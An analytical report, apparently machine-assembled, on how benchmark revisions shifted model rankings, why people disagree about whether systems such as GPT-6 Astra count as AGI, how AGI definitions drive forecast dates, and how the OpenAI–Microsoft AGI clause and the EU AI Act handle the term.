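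Astra and Fable 5.1 did not change between the two versions of the Artificial Analysis index. TNW reported that, on the earlier version, Astra scored five points below Fable 5.1 and level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares that result with the scores Artificial Analysis published for version 4.3. The score for Claude Opus 5 on the older version dates from August.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
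|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Every score fell because the new tests are harder, but Astra's fell the least, so it went from two points behind Opus 5 to two points ahead. OpenAI's new flagship scored no better than the last one on the old version, but six points better on the new version.

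In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added GDP.pdf and an office-work test called AA-Briefcase, dropped GPQA Diamond, improved its grading, and gave more weight to tests with private questions. In version 4.3, it switched to a new edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a test of banking support with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private tasks in simulated office software. The Code, a newsletter that reprinted the announcement, adds that Terminal-Bench also got a new harness, different limits on time and computation, and clearer instructions. The category weights did not change between the two versions.

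At least two of these changes probably helped Astra. It led Fable 5.1 by seven points on GDP.pdf, and it had done worse than Sol on banking support, according to TNW. Neither change is likely to explain the whole five-point swing. A seven-point lead on a test with a tenth of the weight adds only 0.7 points to the total (calculated for this report). The swing must have come from several changes, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

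These revisions were part of a planned move to version 5, and there are good reasons for them. Private questions are harder to practise for, and when version 4.0 replaced an earlier edition, VentureBeat reported that the old tests were saturated. Top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below with that change. Smaller revisions have less effect. When Artificial Analysis changed its grader models and updated the banking test in August 2026, scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same. But if a plot of the index over time doesn't mark the versions, the version changes will look like two sharp declines in ability.

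The newer version is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, because more of its questions are private. Even so, a tie on it doesn't establish that Astra and Fable 5.1 are equally capable in general. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra tied Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, and for many buyers that saving would matter more than a difference of a few points in score.

### Noise, abilities or test conditions

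When two benchmarks rank two models differently, the reason may be chance, or differences in the abilities the benchmarks test or in how the testers ran them. Further runs can help tell these reasons apart.

| Cause of the disagreement | Repeat with new questions | Try another test of the same ability | Change the harness or answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Order may reverse | Order may reverse | Order may reverse |
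| Different abilities | Order holds | Order holds | Order holds |
| Test conditions | Order holds | Order may reverse if conditions differ | Order may reverse |

Sometimes the number of questions is enough to judge how much chance could explain. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, so the standard error of the difference between Astra and Fable 5.1 is about 1.4 points, and the 7.8-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. On GDP.pdf, which uses 100 documents, the standard error would be about 6.4 points if each document counted as one question. Astra's seven-point lead there could easily be chance. (Both errors were calculated for this report and treat the two models' results as independent.)

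Fable 5.1's lead on Humanity's Last Exam could come from greater knowledge or from better tools. Both scores are "with tools", but a model with a better search engine can find more answers. Running both models with the same tools, and again with none, would help to separate these explanations. Test conditions clearly affected Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, which varied with the harness.

The answer format is also a test condition, and it can affect results more than the ability being tested. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to find what best predicted whether two of them would rank models similarly. Sharing a format (multiple choice, a short answer that must match exactly, or free text graded by another model) predicted this about twice as well as testing the same ability. One multiple-choice test of refusal agreed more with other multiple-choice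 tests than with other tests of refusal.

They also compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier collection of results on the same benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.25 on four benchmarks that require an exact match, against 0.74 on the other ten. They attribute the lower correlation to prompting, because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. The exact figures mean little, because only three models appeared in both collections and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

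A disagreement that remains after all of these checks is good evidence that two benchmarks test different abilities, but it doesn't show which abilities they are. BBQ, for example, is a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias.

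Psychologists deal with this by measuring several abilities, each in the same several formats, to see whether scores vary with the ability or the format. AI benchmarks rarely come in matched sets like this, so Desai and colleagues had to use whatever combinations already existed and could not fully separate the effect of format from that of ability.

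## Why do people who accept the same scores disagree about whether general intelligence has been reached?

Nobody disputes the two ARC-AGI-3 scores that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra. Yet TNW reports that OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on the higher score, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model is AGI. Running the test again would not resolve this, because people who accept the same score may still disagree about what AGI means, how easily a system without general intelligence could get that score, or how likely AGI was before the test.

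### Definitions and their verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, June 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. It then applies each definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones assembled this claim from the public debate of 2023 to 2025 and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

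| What counts as AGI | Main example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an educated adult across all cognitive abilities | The AGI score | Not AGI |
| Learning new skills as efficiently as people do | Chollet's ARC tests | Not AGI |
| Reaching a high enough level of both performance and generality | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Only "Emerging AGI" |
| Doing most economically valuable work better than people | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided |
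| Beating people at many cognitive tasks | No single author | AGI, if the tasks are broad enough |

Some people reject all such thresholds. They think a definition of intelligence always reflects a view about which abilities are worth having, so more evidence can't settle whether general intelligence has been reached.

Two definitions of general intelligence can both use a well-educated adult as the standard and still give opposite answers. One requires a system to beat that adult at many tasks, while the other requires it to match the adult in every area. GPT-5 had a perfect score in mathematics and a zero in long-term memory storage, so it can meet the first definition without meeting the second.

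Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the "Levels of AGI" in 2023. The researchers rate how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do, and treat autonomy as a third scale. Their levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. They placed the leading language models of the time on the first level. No public system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

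The economic definition measures something that matters to society, but it mixes ability with cost. A company may replace a worker with a less capable system because it is cheaper, and a system may match human thinking in a field where nobody is paid. Aguilera Briones left open whether AI had met this definition because there was no evidence that it had replaced labour across most occupations.

### How good are the definitions?

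Aguilera Briones also graded the definitions on five criteria. A good definition has a test whose result competent judges would agree on, and it fixes the required breadth in advance. It specifies whether the system must set its own goals and whom or what the system must match. The same rule should also give comparable results over time.

| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard of comparison | Stability |
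|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Economic work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The definition that most readily supports a claim of AGI gets the worst grades. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because Aguilera Briones wrote that definition for the exercise and left the tasks and the comparison group open. A definition that named both in advance would get better grades, and someone using it might still conclude that AGI has been reached. The grades also measure how well a definition would work as a public standard, not whether it describes intelligence correctly.

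Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, the criteria and the grades, and concedes that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same grades. At least one grade is questionable. The paper says that OpenAI's Charter states no position on autonomy, but the Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems".

The evidence behind the learning-efficiency verdict is also out of date. The verdict relied on the winning score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which *ARC-AGI-3* reports came from a model with only 4 billion parameters. Even then, that score was weak evidence of what the largest models could do, and Astra has since surpassed the human baseline in a newer test. Puzzle scores alone can't overturn the educated-adult verdict, however, because a system would need full marks in all ten domains, including memory storage.

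### The dispute in Nature

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes in a Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from an informal definition, which a commenter quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, no single test is decisive, and people should judge machines as they judge one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour.

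Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for UC San Diego. The first is adequate conversation, at the level of a Turing test. In a 2025 experiment at the university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair because very few people reach it.

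Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that good results on many tests are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Developers can train models on a benchmark or on similar data, and the models may then fail in real settings that differ only slightly from the test. Similar behaviour can also come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, including photographs they had not seen before, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about other things.

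The pigeon example is a good warning against inferring general ability from one narrow task, but it has less force against Chen and colleagues, who rely on good performance in many fields. In a more relevant study, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, people and language models often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. The researchers found this weakness by looking at behaviour, so it supports improving behavioural tests more than abandoning them.

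Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that estimate depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and what it costs, as well as on what AI can do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects to applying the same standard to people and machines because, in principle, a huge table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. ARC Prize has released something similar on a small scale, a program that gets 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves.

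Maudlin's more useful point is that the strength of evidence depends on background knowledge. In a grocery shop, a quick glance is enough to tell that something is a piece of fruit, but not if many people have spent a lot of time making convincing imitations. Similarly, a correct answer from a person without a phone is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a system trained to produce such answers. Using this information is not a bias against machines. But the information only weakens the evidence from behaviour, and enough varied behaviour could still make up for that.

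The two sides also disagree about whether intelligence is the skill someone has or how efficiently they acquired it, and no score can settle this. In reply to the objection that models need far more data than children, Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of their chess, but under Chollet's definition the faster learner is much more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge.

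Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse their opponents of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* partly supports this accusation. The term once covered physical tasks such as making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged, most people in the field narrowed it to tasks done at a computer, and some later narrowed it further to economically valuable ones. But the original meaning doesn't clearly favour the sceptics, since Semafor reported in spring 2026 that the physicist who coined the term had said AGI was already here.

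Chen and colleagues make a strong case that leading models have broad, expert-level competence. They have not shown that these models can do "almost all" cognitive tasks, because their tiers cover only some of those tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about their comment, also objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who take the opposing view, claim that models struggle with novelty and long tasks. They wrote before Astra's results, and their claim is harder to maintain now that a model has learned dozens of games without instructions.

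Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that there is no need to infer intelligence in language models because the way they generate text already explains their behaviour. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. This standard is too strict because a complete account of the brain's cells would explain human behaviour too, and nobody would conclude from it that people are not intelligent.

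### Is Astra AGI?

OpenAI's claim does not fit its own definition well, because the Charter is about economically valuable work and ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found mixed results on tests closer to real work. Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor on long office tasks, but lower by roughly as much on a benchmark weighted by economic value. (Elo points are calculated from head-to-head comparisons.) OpenAI may have other evidence, but the 99.9% score alone can't show that Astra meets the Charter's definition.

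ARC Prize called the result a step change in ability and said that Astra meets the standard set by ARC-AGI-3. But it pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize added that it had made clear at the launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Those words appear in neither ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) nor the April version of the paper, though it may have used them elsewhere, for example at the launch event. Its other statements point in different directions:

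- On a page introducing the test, ARC Prize wrote that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" when an artificial system matches human learning efficiency.
- In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues described the coming benchmark as "pointing toward AGI" and identifying what was still missing.
- The April paper called the gap between AI and AGI a moving target that would require new versions of the test.
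- When it released its human data, ARC Prize wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test, Chollet wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI. He said people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could any longer invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

ARC Prize did not change its definition of AGI or raise the pass mark between April and September. The definition covers *any* skill that a human can acquire, and a good result on 55 games can't establish that a system has that range. The paper's criterion for beating the test was to match human action efficiency on games the system had not seen before, averaged across all the private games. ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed the human baseline.

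One rule changed in Astra's favour. The April paper said official scores would not use a harness, because future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding". The Provider Adapter is not task-specific, so allowing it is consistent with that reason. But Astra would not have beaten ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness alone.

The charge that ARC Prize moved its standard is therefore mostly wrong, but ARC Prize encouraged the misunderstanding through its publicity. It advertised that its benchmark "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". Someone who also read the promise to declare AGI once a system matches human learning efficiency could fairly expect a declaration after Astra. In spring 2026, Semafor reported that, according to the Foundation, the test would serve as a warning when true AGI arrives.

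### How far should a high score change a reader's mind?

Even people who share a definition can react differently to the same score. Let *p* be a reader's belief, before seeing the result, that the system is general. Suppose that a general system has a 0.9 probability of scoring high and a non-general system has a probability *q*. After a high score, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)).

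If a reader starts at 20% and *q* is 0.3, the result is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. The table shows how the result depends on *q* and the starting belief. All probabilities in this section are illustrative.

| Chance that a non-general system scores high (*q*) | Reader who starts at 20% | Reader who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 14% |
| 0.18 | 56% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 49% |

If *q* is 0.3, both readers conclude from the score that the system is probably not general. If *q* is 0.05, one concludes that it probably is, and the other is undecided. People who disagree about whether a model "is AGI" may therefore be disagreeing about the value of *q*.

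A system without general intelligence could score high for several reasons. It may have practised on very similar tasks, someone may have tuned it or its harness to the test, or the tasks may not need general intelligence. Suppose these routes to a high score are independent and have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.18. The chance that at least one of them produces a high score, *q*, is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.82, or about 0.3. If the testers could rule out both practice and tuning, *q* would fall to 0.18, and the reader who started at 5% would end at only 21%. Better secrecy wouldn't lower *q* further, because a narrow system could still do well on tasks that don't need general intelligence.

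In Astra's case, harness tuning is the least likely explanation, because the Adapter's memory features contain nothing about the games. Practice is harder to rule out. The private games cover different mechanics from the public ones, which makes practice less likely, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on.

The hardest question is whether the games require general intelligence. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. This is good evidence that Astra was not relying only on memorisation, but it also suggests that the games suit a system that is very good at writing and running rules, as a programmer does. Astra might do worse where the rules are vague or where nobody can say exactly what counts as winning.

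Chen and colleagues could answer that they don't rely on any one test. If a second test were equally informative and independent of the first, the reader who went from 5% to 14% with *q* at 0.3 would then reach 32%. But if the system passed both tests for the same reason, such as extensive training on tasks that a computer can check, the second result would add almost no evidence. Models rank in a similar order on most benchmarks, so the results are unlikely to be fully independent.

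### Necessary, sufficient or indicative

Passing a test is necessary for AGI if every general system would pass it, so failing rules AGI out. It is sufficient if only general systems would pass. It is merely indicative if general systems are more likely to pass than others.

People in these disputes often treat passing a benchmark as necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. The games newsletter Push to Talk quotes a version of this view, that people can be "very confident" there is no AGI while the benchmark remains unsolved. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also presume that a general intelligence would do well on benchmarks. Someone who takes Astra's score as proof of AGI, however, has to treat passing as sufficient.

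The assumptions above support the quoted remark. With *q* at 0.3, a low score reduces the estimate of the reader who started at 20% to about 3%. But this result depends on the assumed 0.9 chance that a general system scores high. A general system may fail because a harness discards its plans after every move, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. If its chance of a high score is only 0.5, a low score leaves the same reader at 15%. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 were therefore weaker evidence against AGI than the remark implies.

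Human results also show that passing the benchmark isn't necessary for general intelligence. ARC Prize's testers finished a public game in 42% of their attempts, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. A high score on the whole set is therefore a stricter requirement than matching a typical person.

Passing ARC-AGI-3 is best treated as suggestive, not conclusive, evidence of general intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) takes a similar view of the whole series and argues that how a system reaches its score is more informative than whether it passes. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, it estimates that leading models used about 20 to 40 times as much cognitive effort as humans to come close to human scores.

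### Moving goalposts

The usual complaint against sceptics is that they name a test, see a machine pass it and then demand something harder. Before the Nature comment, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had argued that AI had already achieved generality. It compares leading language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer now recognised as the first general-purpose one, although later machines far surpass it. On this view, AGI already exists, though its remaining weaknesses need improvement. Chen and colleagues add that critics demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries from AI but not from individual people.

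Sceptics reply that a test that a system has passed may have been a poor one, which can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader thinks a test is equally likely to be strict (*q* = 0.05) or lax (*q* = 0.3), and then a system passes it.

| Belief | First reader, before | First reader, after | Second reader, before | Second reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is general | 20% | 56% | 5% | 21% |
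| The test is lax | 50% | 66% | 50% | 78% |

When a system unexpectedly passes a test of general intelligence, two readers with different prior beliefs about AGI can both reasonably become more suspicious of the test, and the one who doubted AGI more becomes the more suspicious of the two. Both also become more confident that the system is general. A sceptic whose belief in AGI doesn't rise at all needs separate evidence that the test was worthless.

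Objections made before the pass are more convincing than those made afterwards. Early in 2025, the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News, "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo suggested that the first ARC test might only assess image recognition. ARC Prize's own objection to reading too much into Astra's score partly predates the pass, since the April paper had already described short, turn-based games with a small set of actions, though it did not present these features as limits on what a high score would mean.

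A test can be revised without moving the goalposts. Aguilera Briones credits ARC Prize with replacing ARC-AGI-1 openly and applying the new version only to later results. The drawback is that scores on the two versions are not comparable. A fair revision still recognizes the old result, as ARC Prize did when it called Astra's score a major milestone.

The next benchmark will be a better test of whether ARC Prize keeps its standard for AGI. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, but ordinary people can't improve their own brains and rarely make major inventions. A system could therefore fail such a test and still be able to learn everything that people can. Denying that the system is AGI because it failed would raise ARC Prize's current standard.

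## What goes wrong when forecasts, contracts or laws rely on such results?

People can keep disagreeing about Astra while nothing depends on the answer, but a forecasting question has to resolve, and a contract or law has to specify when someone's rights or duties change. Whoever writes one must replace "AGI" with a criterion that a third party can check. The choice of criterion can move a forecast by decades or determine who may use a company's technology.

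### How the definition sets the date

Three groups regularly collect forecasts of advanced AI. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results.

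| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests of conversation, language, mathematics and game-playing | September 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, time horizon | AI has 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including a robotic one | November 2030 |
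| AI Impacts, all tasks | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Different people answered these questions at different times, so the definitions don't account for the whole 71-year spread. But when the Institute asked the same experts two of the questions in one survey, the median answers were still 20 years apart.

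Metaculus's "weakly general" question once had a grander title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its original criteria required a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, score 90% on questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system also had to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

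The "first general AI system" question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine, assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on MMLU, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this definition is both too strict and too loose. A system that could do every remote job would fail if it couldn't build the car. But because none of the tests involves a long project or a new scientific idea, a system might also pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

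Even copies of this question differ. The prediction market Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a 90% average on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject, but a February 2026 copy of Metaculus's text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* mentions only the average. A system that averaged 92% but got 70% in one subject would meet the MMLU requirement in the Metaculus copy but not Manifold's.

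In late October 2026, the lower quartile for the weak question was 23 September 2026, so forecasters as a group gave about a one-in-four chance that some system had already met the criteria. The question can resolve to a past date because it uses the day when a qualifying system's abilities became public, even if the ruling comes later. Some of the early dates may be old forecasts that nobody has updated.

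A forecast can shift by years even when its criteria barely change. The median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030 in a February 2025 copy, April 2033 a year later and November 2030 in October 2026. New evidence probably explains much of this, but the number of forecasters also rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, so some of the movement may come from changes in who took part.

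Forecasters can also disagree widely about when AI will meet a single definition. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AI meeting Metaculus's harder definition by the late 2040s. In 2023 another group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, gave a 25% chance of this happening by around 2029. Samotsvety knew more about AI and had seen ChatGPT, but its members were also more likely to have joined because they thought AI was important.

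### A conditional date and a question about opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI definition is much more demanding than either of Metaculus's. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

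The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Metaculus's medians include the possibility that the event comes very late or never, so the two are not directly comparable. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional median of about 2057. This estimate, calculated for this report, is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

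The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. If experts are slow to recognise AGI, the forecast date will be later than the date AGI arrives. This distinction is easy to obscure. Readers of the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to how it presented another question about what panelists would say, and the Institute revised the wording.

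The panel may be too cautious about near-term progress. Experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This doesn't show that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI, because the AGI question covers every mainly non-physical occupation, not just software.

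### Every task, but not every occupation?

AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked about tasks gave a 50% chance within 45 years, while those asked about occupations gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The table converts these forecasts into dates and adds the later surveys, with figures from Portfolio and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

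| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is hard to justify because, as 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are just bundles of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

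*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later dates to the time needed for economic deployment. But AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation, which doesn't require anyone to deploy them. Respondents may have thought about deployment anyway, or about jobs such as the priesthood, where people may want a human even if a machine could do the work. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. A planner who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 therefore relies heavily on how respondents read one question.

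The 2024 sample also has limits. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks staff of the leading AI companies were underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The method of combining answers also affects the forecast. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. The mean is 41%, but the median is 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the effect of switching to medians as high, but expresses very low confidence that the switch is an improvement.

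Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers say it already exists. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks the systems were not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The poll is too small to show what the field as a whole believes, but its respondents could hardly have given these answers if "AGI" had meant doing every human task more cheaply.

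Combining forecasts from different people can hide differences in how they define what they are predicting. The forecasting company FutureSearch plots several forecasters' dates using a single definition: machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters.

### Forecasts from a time horizon

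The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, bases its forecasts partly on METR's time horizon. To do this, the forecasters must judge how long the horizon has to become. In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one.

This change would have brought his forecast forward even without new data. Reducing the requirement by a factor of three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. METR has published doubling times of 89 to 196 days for different periods, so the forecast would move forward by about five to ten months (calculated for this report). The shift would be smaller if growth speeds up over time, as some forecasters expect.

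FutureSearch attributes Kokotajlo and Lifland's shorter timelines in early 2026 to rapid progress at Anthropic. Progress may well be the main reason, but the new requirement can account for those five to ten months of Kokotajlo's shift, so only the rest needs another explanation.

The assumed growth rate matters more than the requirement. A horizon of 12 hours has to double 7.4 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 1.8 years if it doubles every 89 days and four years if it doubles every 196 days (calculated for this report). Kokotajlo's lower requirement may still be right, for example if he now thinks systems need less independence to do the work he has in mind. But a reader who sees only the new date can't tell how much of the change comes from a new view of what AI needs to do.

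### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement came to include an "AGI clause". According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI as its Charter defines it, in terms of "most economically valuable work". According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a declaration by OpenAI would have triggered the clause. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to say it had reached AGI and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

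The two companies revised the provision in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, and an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. These changes reduced the stakes and the conflict of interest, but the panel would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

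In April 2026 the companies removed the clause. Exame reports that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI does not have to announce whether it has reached AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that, under the new terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The Irish Times writes that Microsoft keeps a licence *after* 2032, but Exame and The Decoder both say the licence ends that year.

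*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described another revision in July. Its main term, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already part of the April agreement, so the revision may not have changed much.

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Less than five months later, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. Under the original clause, the two companies might then have had to argue about whether a score on puzzle games ended Microsoft's access, although OpenAI might also have worded its declaration more carefully. A calendar date such as 2032 avoids this dispute, but it does not reflect what the technology can do by then.

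### What evidence could an expert panel use?

The panel would have needed evidence about work, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't provide. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. Models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88 to 97% by 2030.

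Those rates would not settle the question, because the study counts work of minimally sufficient quality as a success, while the clause required AI to outperform people. The study also covers only tasks that a language model could attempt in text.

The panel would have had to decide how much of the economy to count. Suppose, using invented figures, that non-physical work produces 75% of all economic value, and that the text-based part of it produces 45% of all economic value. If AI outperforms people on 95% of the text-based work and on nothing else, it outperforms them on work that produces 43% of all economic value, or 57% of the value of non-physical work. The same results would therefore pass the test only if "work" excluded physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this ambiguity by excluding physical tasks and setting a cost limit in advance.

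Experts would also have needed information outsiders lack, such as the data a model was trained on. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, shows how they might get it. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under protocols that cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes. They aren't judging whether OpenAI has AGI, but a panel with similar access could at least have checked whether a high score came from training on very similar tasks.

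### Laws and safety rules that avoid the term

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "general-purpose AI models", not on AGI. The definition requires a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. It sets no human baseline, so a model can meet it and still be much worse than people at many tasks.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users.

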